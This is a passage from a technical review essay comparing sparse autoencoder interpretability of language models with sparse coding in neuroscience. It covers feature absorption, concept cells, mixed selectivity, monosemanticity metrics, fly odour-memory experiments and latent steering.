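4. All the responses pass through a space of only M dimensions, so the table's rank can't exceed M. This contradicts step 3.

The theorem depends on the condition that any two features can occur together. For example, four features can point up, down, left and right in a two-dimensional space. If up never occurs with down, and left never occurs with right, a ReLU encoder recovers all four exactly. Elhage and colleagues' toy network learned this arrangement in training. Real text probably has many features that rarely or never occur together, so the theorem doesn't imply that a trained SAE must do badly. It also doesn't give the size of the gap.

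### How large is the gap?

O'Neill and Klindt compared a standard SAE with sparse coding and with an encoder that had an extra layer, using artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the correlation between true and recovered feature strengths was more than 10 percent higher for sparse coding than for the others. Sparse coding and the larger encoder also recovered the dictionary about 10 percent better than the SAE. So a weak encoder can result in wrong directions as well as wrong strengths.

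Sparse coding did better in essentially all the settings tested, and its advantage was larger where an exact solution is theoretically possible. But the data were small and simple, with independent, equally common features. The SAEs were also of the 2023 type, without the later Top-k or JumpReLU rules, so the sizes of these differences may not apply to current SAEs.

The team then tried the larger encoder on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Its reconstruction error was 0.051, compared with 0.062 for the standard SAE, both with about 40 latents active. GPT-4's descriptions of 200 latents from each were about equally good at predicting when the latents were active. O'Neill and Klindt take this as a sign that a stronger encoder doesn't make latents less interpretable, which seems right. Given what Heap and colleagues later found with random networks, the result isn't much evidence that either set of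 latents matches what GPT-2 computes. The larger encoder still made a single pass, so this experiment didn't test competition between latents on a language model.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, examined how well trained SAEs encode their inputs without a search. They trained Top-k, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on a small Pythia model, each with 16,384 latents and about 40 active. For a given set of active latents, the best code should leave an error at right angles to all of their decoder directions. The SAEs came closer to this during training but never reached it. This test takes the set of active latents as given, so it doesn't show whether the encoder selected the right ones.

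When the encoder had to use the same directions as the decoder, training pushed the directions of latents that were often active together towards right angles. Other latents could still overlap, since their overlap seldom mattered. When the encoder had its own directions, latents that were often active together could keep overlapping decoder directions, because training made each one's encoder direction nearly perpendicular to the other's decoder direction, as in the two-element solution above.

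A learned offset can also compensate, but only on average. Suppose latent 1 adds 0.8 times its activity to the input of latent 2, and its activity averages 1 when latent 2 should be active. An offset of −0.8 then cancels the average effect, but latent 2 comes out 0.4 too high when latent 1's activity is 1.5, and 0.8 too low when latent 1 is off. An LCA would adjust the inhibition for each input, whereas a fixed encoder relies on the usual relationships between latents. This may be why the gap can grow on text unlike the training data, as Costa and Tolooshams note.

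### Encoders that take several steps

One way to reduce the gap is to keep a trained SAE's decoder and replace its encoder with a search. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in 2024. On O'Neill and Klindt's artificial data, this method gave the most accurate codes when the true dictionary was known. Another way is to train with an iterative encoder from the start, as Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) did with matching pursuit in *From Flat to Hierarchical*.

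Matching pursuit picks the latent that best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. In the three-element example, the matches are 1, 0.48 and 0.2, so it picks the first latent. What remains is 0.2d₃, which matches the second latent by only 0.08 and the third by 0.2. It therefore picks the third and finishes with the right code, even though the second latent matched the original input much better than the third did.

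Matching pursuit can go wrong because it doesn't undo its choices. If d₂ overlaps d₁ and d₃ by 0.6 each and the input is d₁ + d₃, the matches are 1, 1.2 and 1, so matching pursuit picks the second latent first, although it isn't in the input. An LCA with λ = 0.1 would settle at about 0.07 for the second latent and 0.86 for the other two. Matching pursuit is also slow on a large model because it needs at least one step for each active latent.

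Costa, Fel and colleagues report that their encoder captured hierarchical features that standard SAEs missed. In a hierarchy, a specific feature matters only once a general one is present, so it makes sense to look for it after subtracting the general one. This is an advantage if language models organize features hierarchically, but the better fit alone doesn't show that they do.

### Feature absorption

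A hierarchy can also cause a problem that a better search doesn't solve. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) calls it feature absorption. It describes latents that seemed to detect words beginning with a particular letter but failed to respond to some of those words. For example, a latent for words that begin with S might be off for "short" because a latent specific to "short" encodes its first letter instead.

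The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the directions for "begins with S" and "short" are perpendicular unit vectors, p and c. The word "short" always has both features, so its activation is p + c. As with the diagonal arrow in the first section, a single latent in the direction (p + c)/√2 reconstructs this activation as well as two separate latents do, with a penalty of 1.41λ instead of 2λ. Training therefore favours a combined "short" latent and a general "begins with S" latent that turns off whenever the combined one is on.

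A one-pass encoder can do this because the direction p − c gives 1 for other words that begin with S and 0 for "short". A perfect search over the same dictionary would also choose only the combined latent, so absorption comes from the objective and is not simply a failure of the encoder. According to Costa and Tolooshams, Dorrell (2026) also derived absorption from the conditions for an optimal sparse dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by changing the training task so that a small part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activations without the rest. The general latents then can't depend on specific ones to represent their features.

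End-stopping in V1 is much the same phenomenon. A neuron that responds to short bars stops responding to a long one because other neurons represent the long bar more efficiently. Neuroscientists count this as a success for sparse coding because V1 neurons behave this way. Interpretability researchers count it as a fault because someone monitoring the "begins with S" latent would expect it to be active for every word that begins with S. Explaining away makes a code more efficient, but it means that a latent may be inactive either because the feature is absent or because another latent already accounts for it.

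### Do features compete inside a transformer?

A search that finds a better sparse code runs outside the language model, so its success would show that the code can describe the activations, but not that the model computes the code or that its features compete. Bricken and colleagues avoided such a search partly for this reason. Like a simple encoder, the neurons in the next layer begin with a weighted sum and a nonlinearity, so a feature that cannot be recovered in a single pass may be of little use to them. O'Neill and Klindt reply that a transformer's activations are the product of many layers, and that a one-pass encoder may be too conservative. Both points are reasonable, and deciding between them requires evidence about the model itself.

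Transformers do have one built-in kind of competition, which is closer to divisive normalization than to an LCA. Before a layer reads the residual stream, most models rescale the whole vector to a standard length. Suppose that length is 1, and the vector contains two features at right angles with strengths of 3 and 4. The vector's original length is 5, so rescaling reduces the first feature's strength to 0.6. Adding a third feature of strength 12, at right angles to both, raises the original length to 13, and the first feature's rescaled strength falls to 0.23. The new feature shrinks the existing ones by the same factor, however much each overlaps with it, so this rescaling can't explain anything away.

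There is also evidence of more specific suppression. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a component that moves information between tokens, that reduces earlier layers' predictions of words already in the text. Removing an earlier component that promotes such a word also removes some of the suppression, so the model partly compensates for the loss. Similarly, removing a winning unit in an LCA releases the units it was inhibiting. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead it to decline to answer by default, and other features, active for familiar people and things, that suppress them. Artificially activating the second group could make the model invent answers about unfamiliar names.

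These are learned interactions in which one feature reduces the effect of another. But researchers did not show in either case that suppression depends on how much two features overlap, or that it stops the model from counting the same evidence twice. Models may also use overlap instead of suppressing it. Costa and Tolooshams cite work by Prieto and colleagues (2026), who found that related features in toy networks can overlap so that they reinforce each other, rather like the excitatory connections between similar neurons in V1.

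A closer equivalent of Chettih and Harvey's experiment would add a small amount of one latent's decoder direction to the residual stream and measure how other latents change several layers later. The measurement has to come later because, in the same layer, the SAE's encoder would produce a change in overlapping latents even if the language model did nothing. Researchers would also need to add random vectors of the same size to control for the rescaling and for ordinary disruption. If the model explains features away, latents similar to the stimulated one should fall more than dissimilar ones, mainly when the similar latents and the stimulated one could account for the same text.

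## Does one unit stand for one thing?

Neither sparse activity nor competition guarantees that a neuron or a latent responds to only one thing, so selectivity has to be tested separately. V1 is a poor place to test it, because neurons there respond to short edges, which are part of many different objects. The neurons that come closest to having one recognizable meaning are in the human medial temporal lobe, a group of structures deep in the brain, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, that is important for memory.

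### One person in many pictures

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight patients with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures started, and fine wires alongside the electrodes picked up impulses from nearby neurons. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The team worked out which pictures had activated a neuron, then in a second session showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures. A typical second session had 89 pictures of 14 people or things, each shown six times for one second at a time.

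Over 21 sessions the team recorded 993 units. About a third were single neurons, and the rest were small clusters of neurons that the electrodes could not separate. A unit counted as responding to a picture only if its firing rose more than five standard deviations above its baseline. By this standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to 2.8 percent of the pictures. Of the 132 units, 51 were "invariant", meaning that their firing separated the views of one person or thing from all the other pictures better than it separated any of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures from the rest.

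One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston on her own and to almost nothing else among 87 pictures, not even pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A face and a written name share no visual pattern, so this unit can't have been detecting some detail of the photographs. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both pictures of a person or thing and the written name, although not every session included names. One cluster of neurons responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House.

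Neuroscientists call these neurons concept cells. Definitions vary, and *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* uses a strict one that requires a unit to respond to exactly one picture and to the corresponding written name. Of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 qualified.

### Why these are probably not grandmother cells

A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one person or thing, such as your grandmother. Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected this interpretation of the Jennifer Aniston unit in the same paper, despite the resemblance. Some of their units responded to two different people or things. A half-hour session also covers only a tiny portion of what a person might recognize, so a neuron that responds to one subject in the session may respond to many others outside it. And if each neuron had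 only one preferred subject, finding it so quickly would take remarkable luck.

To put numbers on the last argument, suppose that a patient recognizes 10,000 things and each neuron responds to exactly one of them. The 88 pictures in a session would then activate 0.9 percent of the neurons. With a typical 42 units recorded per session, experimenters should find roughly one responsive unit in every three sessions. They found about eight per session. The patients' familiarity with the subjects of the pictures must have helped, but it would have to account for a twentyfold difference.

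In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many things one of these neurons responds to. They wrote a for the fraction of all recognizable things that activate a neuron, which is a form of lifetime sparseness, and treated every value of a as equally likely beforehand. If a neuron responds to s of S pictures, Bayes' rule gives

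$$p(a\mid s)=(S+1)\binom{S}{s}a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

The average of this distribution is (s + 1)/(S + 2), which is about 2 percent for a neuron that responds to one of 100 pictures and still about 1 percent for one that responds to none. One neuron therefore provides very little information about a, so Waydo and colleagues extended the method to combine all the units in a session. From 1,425 units in 34 sessions, they got an average of 0.54 percent, or 1.2 percent with a more lenient definition of a response.

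If an adult recognizes between 10,000 and 30,000 kinds of object, a neuron that responds to 0.54 percent of them responds to about 50 to 150. At the same rate, a typical picture activates about five million of the roughly one billion neurons in the region. The code is very sparse, but each neuron responds to many things and each thing activates many neurons. Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008) put this conclusion in the title of a later article, *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*.

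Waydo and colleagues regard their figure as an upper bound, because electrodes miss silent neurons and because familiar pictures may be unusually effective at triggering responses. They also raise the possibility that the neurons signal which things a person has encountered recently. The relevant total might then be a few hundred things rather than tens of thousands, and a neuron might respond to only one or a few of them.

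### Most of the neurons are nearly silent

The estimate assumes that all neurons have the same a, and the data don't fit this well. With a at 0.54 percent, about 16 of the 42 units in a typical session should have responded, but only about half that many did. The number of pictures that activated at least one unit was close to the prediction (16 observed, 18 predicted). So a smaller group of neurons produced most of the responses.

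Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, confirmed this with newer, more detailed recordings. A model with a single value of *a* for all units fitted extremely poorly. A model with two groups fitted the hippocampus data very well: 7 percent of the units responded to about 2.6 percent of the pictures, and the other 93 percent responded to about 0.1 percent. The fit was worse in some neighbouring areas, and Magyar and Collins don't claim that the groups are different kinds of cell. Different neurons might be the active ones if the stimuli were musical tunes instead of famous people.

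With the same 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a neuron in the first group responds to 260 to 780 things, and a neuron in the second, nearly silent group responds to 10 to 30. The earlier figure of 50 to 150 fits neither group. By these numbers, about 85 percent of the neurons that respond to exactly one of a hundred pictures belong to the nearly silent group. A neuron that seems to respond only to Jennifer Aniston is therefore more likely to respond to a few dozen things than to hundreds.

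Magyar and Collins think that people store far more concepts than this, perhaps a million if individual memories count. A picture may also bring several related concepts to mind at once, so they relate the quantities by

$$a=\frac{(\text{concepts active at once})\times(\text{concepts per neuron})}{\text{total concepts}}$$

After correcting for units that contain more than one neuron, they estimate a at 0.06 percent for the nearly silent group. With a million concepts, the numerator is then 600. If a picture activates 20 related concepts, for example, we divide 600 by 20 and find that each neuron helps represent about 30 concepts.

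"Jennifer Aniston" may not be the right description of the famous unit. It later responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in a television series, so perhaps it represents the series, or the memory of an episode. A description chosen after seeing the responses can nearly always be broadened to cover one more of them, so a fair test needs pictures that weren't used to choose the description.

### Context and visual similarity

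A neuron with one meaning should keep that meaning when the context changes. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) had nine patients learn and then recall short stories, with two different stories about the same person or place. Of 737 units, 33 distinguished between the people or places while the patients were learning the stories, and only one of these also responded differently to the two stories. A decoder using all the units identified the person a story was about 84 percent of the time, but it identified the story only 46 percent of the time, when chance was 50 percent.

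Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found somewhat more influence of context. Their 16 patients compared pairs of pictures according to a question, such as which object was bigger. Out of 3,109 neurons, 597 responded differently to different pictures and 200 to different questions, with 73 in both groups. Only 50 responded to specific combinations of picture and question, such as a train when the question was about brightness, though chance would produce only about three. The team had chosen pictures already known to activate neurons, which inflates the 597 relative to the other counts.

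A more serious challenge to concept cells is that some of them may respond to visual similarity. Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, showed patients 500 pictures from 50 categories and placed the pictures on a map according to how an image-recognition network represented them. Of 121 neurons selective for categories, 39 responded to a single category and 82 to several. For 45 of those 82, the categories were close together on the map. One picture showed apples in an indoor scene, which put it among the chairs on the map, and a neuron that responded to chairs also responded to it. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports a similar result with a map built from recordings in visual areas of the brain.

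In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) dispute this kind of account. They object that the study they discuss showed each picture only once and used a lenient definition of a response, and that the neurons responded too late for ordinary visual processing. They describe a neuron that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T, to his written name and to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three actors appeared in the *Rocky* films. Neither visual similarity nor appearing in the same films explains that pattern very well, but an association from the patient's own experience might.

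Visual similarity can't explain why some neurons respond to written names. But most selective neurons in the recordings above don't respond to names, and visual similarity could still explain their responses. How selective a neuron looks also depends on what counts as a response. Cao and colleagues required a rise of 1.5 standard deviations, compared with five in the 2005 recordings, and a lower threshold makes neurons look less selective.

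### When a mixture is useful

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) argued in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* that neurons with mixed responses are more useful than neurons with one meaning. The search for neurons with one meaning assumes that mixed responses are less useful, or at least less interesting.

Suppose neuron 1 is active when a monkey does a certain task, neuron 2 is active when the monkey sees a certain picture, and a third cell should fire when exactly one of them is active. The third cell fires if the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold. Each weighted input must exceed the threshold by itself, and the threshold can't be negative, because the cell must stay silent when neither neuron is active. The two inputs together therefore also exceed the threshold, so the cell wrongly fires when both neurons are active. Adding a neuron that responds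 only when both are active solves the problem. If the first two neurons have responses a and b, each 0 or 1, the added neuron's response is ab, and the third cell can compute a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one is active and 0 otherwise.

Neuroscientists call this kind of response nonlinear mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues studied recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of pictures in two tasks. Many neurons responded to combinations of task and pictures. When the researchers removed each neuron's average preference for one task, they could still decode the task from the population. The population's responses also varied along fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This suggests that the mixtures help with the task, but the experimenters did not manipulate them to test this.

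Mixed responses seem to be common elsewhere. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues examined more than 14,000 units from 43 cortical regions and found that the neurons rarely fell into distinct functional groups. Stefano Fusi, who worked on both this study and Rigotti's, criticized decades of research for "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood" in a statement from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute (2026). Discarding them would make neurons with one meaning seem more typical than they are.

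The medial temporal lobe may work differently from prefrontal cortex. If a neuron responds to a friend in every context, whatever the brain learns about the friend in one place carries over to another. Neurons that respond to combinations let a simple readout draw more distinctions, but they make this kind of generalization harder.

Mixed selectivity also complicates the usual reason for training an SAE, that a polysemantic neuron is a sum of separate features. In the example above, the three neurons respond (1, 0, 0) to the task alone, (0, 1, 0) to the picture alone and (1, 1, 1) to both. The first two patterns add up to (1, 1, 0), so an SAE would need another latent for the combination. A latent with an oddly specific meaning might therefore represent something the network computes and uses.

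### What a latent's strongest examples leave out

Someone who judges a latent from the passages that activate it most has the same problem as an experimenter with a hundred pictures. A latent that is active on one token in a thousand will be active a million times in a billion tokens of text. The 20 strongest examples are 0.002 percent of those occasions, and they are not a random sample. If a latent responded strongly to legal contracts and weakly to cooking, sport and weather, the top examples would all be contracts.

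Interpretability researchers can do much better than that, because they can record every activation on as much text as they like. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 for a latent that seemed to detect Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in their data but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was 25 percent when the latent was barely active and 98 percent at high activations, so looking at only the strongest examples would have suggested a nearly perfect detector.

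It is unclear how much the weak activations matter. Each adds little to the reconstruction, and some may be noise, but together they can add up. Anyone who takes a weak activation to mean that the concept is present will be wrong most of the time.

### Specificity and sensitivity

The figures for Arabic measure specificity, the share of a latent's activity that occurs when the concept is present. (Statisticians call this precision and use "specificity" for something else.) Sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent is active. If 1,000 tokens are in Arabic and a latent is active on 450 of them and on 50 others, its specificity is 90 percent and its sensitivity is 45 percent. A latent can score high on one and low on the other, and both must be high before we can infer anything from its inactivity.

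Auto-interpretability scores mostly measure specificity. Suppose a concept occurs in one passage in a thousand and the latent misses half of those passages. A typical test uses 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't. Only about one in 2,000 of the inactive passages contains the concept, so the test has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of including even one miss. So the latent could get a perfect score with a sensitivity of only 50 percent.

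Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested sensitivity more directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write new texts resembling the ones that activated a latent, then checked whether the latent was active on them. They did not have to describe the latent in words first. Many latents that were easy to interpret had poor sensitivity, and average sensitivity fell as the dictionaries got larger.

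### Scores for monosemanticity

Filus and Pokuciński (2026) write in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that there is still no agreed way to define or measure monosemanticity in an SAE. Some scores use labelled examples of concepts, while others measure how similar a latent's activating inputs are to one another.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) used labelled text to compare SAE latents with the individual coordinates of the activation vector in Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they found the 80 units with the highest average activation. On text labelled by part of speech, all four concepts shared about 38 percent of these units in the original model and 18 percent in an SAE with about 16,000 latents.

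This count ignores how strongly a shared unit responds to each concept, so the team also compared whole distributions of activations. If f₁ to f_k are a unit's distributions for k concepts, M is their average and H is entropy, the separability score is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac1k\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

D is 0 if the unit responds in the same way to every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. The averages over all units were:

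| Labelled text | Original model | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Types of named entity | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

The SAEs do better on every dataset, but a unit can separate concepts without having a single meaning. A unit that always has an activation of 10 for sport and 20 for politics would score 1, even though it responds to both. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this because they think such a unit may still count as monosemantic. That is a very loose use of the word, since anyone using the unit would need to know its exact activation to tell which meaning applied.

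The score also favours latents that are rarely active. A unit that is active for only one of the concepts scores 1. With four equally common labels, a latent that is active on a single example therefore always scores 1, and one that is active on two random examples does so a quarter of the time. Larger dictionaries tend to have more latents that are rarely active, so some of the improvement in the table could be an artifact. Recalculating the score with shuffled labels would show how much.

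Scores based on similarity don't need labels, but they depend on how researchers measure similarity. One such score uses a separate network to turn the images that activate a latent into vectors, then takes the average cosine similarity between them. Filus and Pokuciński found that this average was 0.52 for arbitrary pairs of images with a network called CLIP and 0.07 with another called DINOv3, so a latent that was active on random images would get about those scores. In their comparison, SAEs trained on CLIP scored highest, at least partly because of this difference.

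Their alternative compares the sets of latents that are active on two images, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. If latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active on one image and 1, 2, 5 and 6 on another, the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, where the older score is least inflated, the two scores mostly agreed, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases. But the new score can be low even for a latent with one clear meaning. A latent for the colour red, for example, would be active on cars, apples and sunsets, which have few other latents in common. Filus and Pokuciński tested only models that process images, so it is unknown how the score behaves on text.

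### Words with several meanings

Ambiguous words are a more natural test for language models, because the token stays the same while the meaning changes. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi et al., 2025) uses pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space", which can mean outer space or room on a shelf. If the latents are monosemantic, the word should activate the same main latent when its meaning is the same in both sentences, and a different one when its meaning differs.

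A latent that only detects the token "space" would fail this test, but auto-interpretability scores would not reveal the failure. Minegishi and colleagues found that newer SAE designs, which reconstruct activations more accurately for the same number of active latents, did not necessarily distinguish meanings better. Later layers of the language model distinguished them better than early ones. This is expected, because an early layer has incorporated little information from the surrounding words, and an SAE can't recover a distinction that the model hasn't yet made.

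### One latent becomes several

Larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one latent that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in a dictionary with 512 latents. They found three in a dictionary with 4,096. One responded mainly to the letters, another to the digits, and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not been looking for.

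The training objective encourages this splitting. Suppose that activations for base64 come in two equally common forms, m + d and m − d, with d at right angles to m. A single latent in the direction m leaves an error of ‖d‖² every time. Two latents, one for each form, leave no error, and since only one is active at a time, L0 doesn't increase. So whenever a concept takes more than one form, a larger dictionary can reduce the error by splitting it.

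Whether "base64" is one thing or three therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary. The medial temporal estimates have a similar weakness, since the number of things per neuron depends on how finely we divide what a person can recognize. Splitting also helps explain why larger SAEs do better on some monosemanticity scores. A latent for football results will rarely be active on business news, but a latent for winning might be. Narrower latents will therefore look purer even if the model treats all kinds of winning alike.

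Sensitivity is a useful check on this. Suppose a latent that detects 90 percent of legal text splits cleanly into latents for contracts, statutes and court judgments, which each make up a third of legal text. Each new latent detects only 30 percent of all legal text, but it should still detect 90 percent of its own kind. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity with texts that resembled each latent's own examples, so clean splits alone would not have lowered the scores. Sensitivity still fell in larger dictionaries, which suggests that many latents have gaps that a reader could not predict from their examples. Feature absorption would produce such gaps, and so would splits that have little to do with meaning. Researchers could distinguish a clean split from a loss of coverage by measuring how much of the text about the original concept activates at least one of the narrower latents.

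## Disrupting the code and measuring behaviour

A neuron or latent can be active only rarely and have one clear meaning even if nothing downstream depends on it. To find out whether an animal or a model computes with its sparse units, experimenters have to disturb the units and measure what changes. The clearest example comes from the fruit fly's sense of smell.

### Odour memories in the fruit fly

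Flies store odour memories in the mushroom body, which has about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Many of the neurons that bring odour signals to these cells respond to most odours, but only 5 to 10 percent of Kenyon cells respond to any given odour. Neuroscientists think that when a shock accompanies an odour, the output connections of the active Kenyon cells change, so the fly later avoids that odour.

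If two odours activate many of the same cells, a memory of one will affect the response to the other. When 5 percent of 2,000 cells respond to each odour, two unrelated odours activate 100 cells each and share about 5. If half the cells responded to each odour, each would activate 1,000 cells and the two would share about 500.

In *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) traced this sparseness to APL, a single large inhibitory neuron on each side of the brain. Activating Kenyon cells excited APL, and activating APL almost abolished the Kenyon cells' responses to odours. The feedback seems to pool activity from the whole population, because blocking the output of all Kenyon cells greatly increased their responses, while blocking any one of the three main classes had little or no effect.

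The team switched APL off using a mutant protein that stops a neuron from releasing its transmitter above about 30 °C. They then imaged Kenyon cells while presenting seven odours. With APL blocked, each odour activated more Kenyon cells, and the response patterns for different odours became more alike.

In the behavioural test, the similar odours were 4:1 and 1:4 mixtures of the same fruity-smelling chemicals. The dissimilar odours were the 4:1 mixture and an unrelated chemical, δ-decalactone. Each fly received shocks while smelling the 4:1 mixture for a minute. Five minutes later it could move between the two odours of its pair, and the team measured how much more time it spent with the unpunished odour than it had before training.

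The genetic method put the protein into neither, one or both of a fly's APL neurons at random, so the control flies had the same genes and upbringing as the others. The team tested 694 flies individually, then dissected them to see which group each belonged to. At 32 °C, flies with both neurons blocked were worse than the controls at learning to tell the similar odours apart, but did just as well with the dissimilar pair. At 21 °C, when the protein has no effect, they were not impaired. The effect of the protein depended on temperature for the similar odours (p = 0.0012) but not for the dissimilar ones (p = 0.53).

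Recordings alone could have shown only that flies confuse odours with overlapping Kenyon cell responses, and the chemical similarity of the odours might have caused both the overlap and the confusion. Lin and colleagues changed the overlap and kept the odours the same, which is much stronger evidence that the fly uses this code. They acknowledge that blocking APL might impair discrimination for reasons unrelated to sparseness, although the flies' normal performance on dissimilar odours rules out a general learning problem. A definitive test would be to create memories by activating chosen sets of Kenyon cells that differ in size and overlap, but this was not technically possible at the time.

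### How much sparseness a fly needs

The dissimilar pair also helps separate the effects of sparseness and overlap. Blocking APL made the response to the 4:1 mixture less sparse, but that response still overlapped little with the response to δ-decalactone, and flies could still learn to tell the two odours apart. Sparseness therefore seems to matter because it reduces overlap, the advantage Barlow emphasized in 2001 after giving up the argument from compression.

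When Lin and colleagues used a weaker disruption, reducing APL's ability to make its transmitter instead of blocking its output, some Kenyon cell responses rose modestly and sparseness did not change. Earlier experiments with similar manipulations had found better learning. The team suggests that slightly stronger responses make a memory easier to retrieve, as long as they don't add much overlap.

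Extreme sparseness would have drawbacks too. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* notes that if each odour had only one Kenyon cell, a fly would miss the odour whenever that cell failed to respond. Some overlap also helps a fly treat slightly different versions of an odour as the same. The best level of sparseness may depend on training. *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice* reports that similar odours activate overlapping sets of the most reliable cells, while less reliable cells distinguish between those odours but become useful only after many training trials.

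### Why the fly does not settle the question for cortex

The fly result supports sparse activity more than sparse coding in Olshausen and Field's sense. APL responds to the Kenyon cells' combined activity and inhibits all of them, so it acts roughly like a shared threshold that rises with that activity. A shared threshold can't produce explaining away, in which cells that account for the same part of an input suppress one another, so the fly can evidently keep its odour memories apart without that kind of competition.

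The experiment is also hard to repeat in V1. In the fly, blocking a single neuron, APL, removes most of the relevant inhibition, and APL connects only to the mushroom body. Inhibition in V1 comes from many interneurons of several types, which also keep excitation under control, so blocking them would disrupt much more than sparseness. V1 also sends signals to many areas that may use its code differently, whereas the fly's odour memories depend on a known set of connections.

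### How few neurons can a mouse detect?

Experimenters have also added activity to a few neurons in cortex and tested whether the animal notices. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, did this in the part of mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They first trained mice to lick for a reward when diffuse light activated many neurons there. They then aimed a laser at chosen groups of 5 to 200 neurons and counted how many of the targeted neurons responded.

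Detection began to rise above the false-alarm rate at about 14 active neurons, was halfway to its maximum at about 22, and was close to the maximum at about 37. Each neuron fired about 10 extra impulses, so the mice could detect roughly 140 impulses among the ordinary activity of the cortex. An earlier estimate, from less precise stimulation, was about 60 neurons. In other experiments, animals sometimes detected strong stimulation of a single neuron, but for most neurons they did not.

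Dalgleish and colleagues see this as support for the sparse coding hypothesis. It shows that a signal from very few neurons can affect behaviour, which a sparse code requires. But the mice only had to report that something had happened, and a downstream area could do that by counting impulses, without using a sparse code.

One of the team's results fits this simpler explanation. Mice got better at detecting small groups from one session to the next, with average detection rising from 17 to 28 percent of trials. They improved about as much whether the experimenters stimulated the same neurons again or different ones. If the mice had learned to recognize a particular pattern, practice should have helped less with new neurons. Dalgleish and colleagues cite an experiment in visual cortex in which learning may have been more specific, since it seemed to carry over only to neurons with similar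 tuning. A better test of sparse coding would reward an animal for telling apart two groups of neurons that are equal in size and fire the same number of impulses.

These thresholds also depend heavily on training. According to *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*, a few thousand trials lowered the smallest electric current that monkeys could detect in visual cortex from about 50 to 5 microamps. The smallest number of neurons that a trained animal can detect may therefore be a poor guide to how many it normally relies on.

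*A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited* found that stimulating neurons normally silenced by inhibition could improve mice's perception of faint whisker stimuli. This is almost the opposite of the fly result, but the tasks differ. More activity can make up for a weak signal when a stimulus is barely detectable, whereas a fly choosing between two strong, similar odours needs to keep their activity patterns distinct.

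### Ablation, steering and editing

Interventions on a language model are much more precise, since a researcher can change one latent's contribution and leave the rest of the activation untouched. Suppose a latent has activity fᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ. To set its activity to a new value c, the researcher replaces the activation x with

$$x' = x + (c-f_i)\,d_i$$

and lets the model continue from there. The part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place.

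Setting c to zero, called ablation, tests whether the latent's contribution matters on texts where it is active. A small effect is hard to interpret, because later layers may compensate for the loss or another latent may carry the same information.

Setting c to a high value is a form of steering. If raising a latent described as "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the latent's direction can influence the output. But steering often uses values well beyond the latent's normal range, so it may produce effects that never occur when the model processes ordinary text.

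Targeted editing is a more demanding test because the edit has to change one fact without changing related facts. It measures whether the latent separates one piece of information from others, but the results with frozen random decoders show that even this test needs a baseline.

### Can latents improve a classifier?

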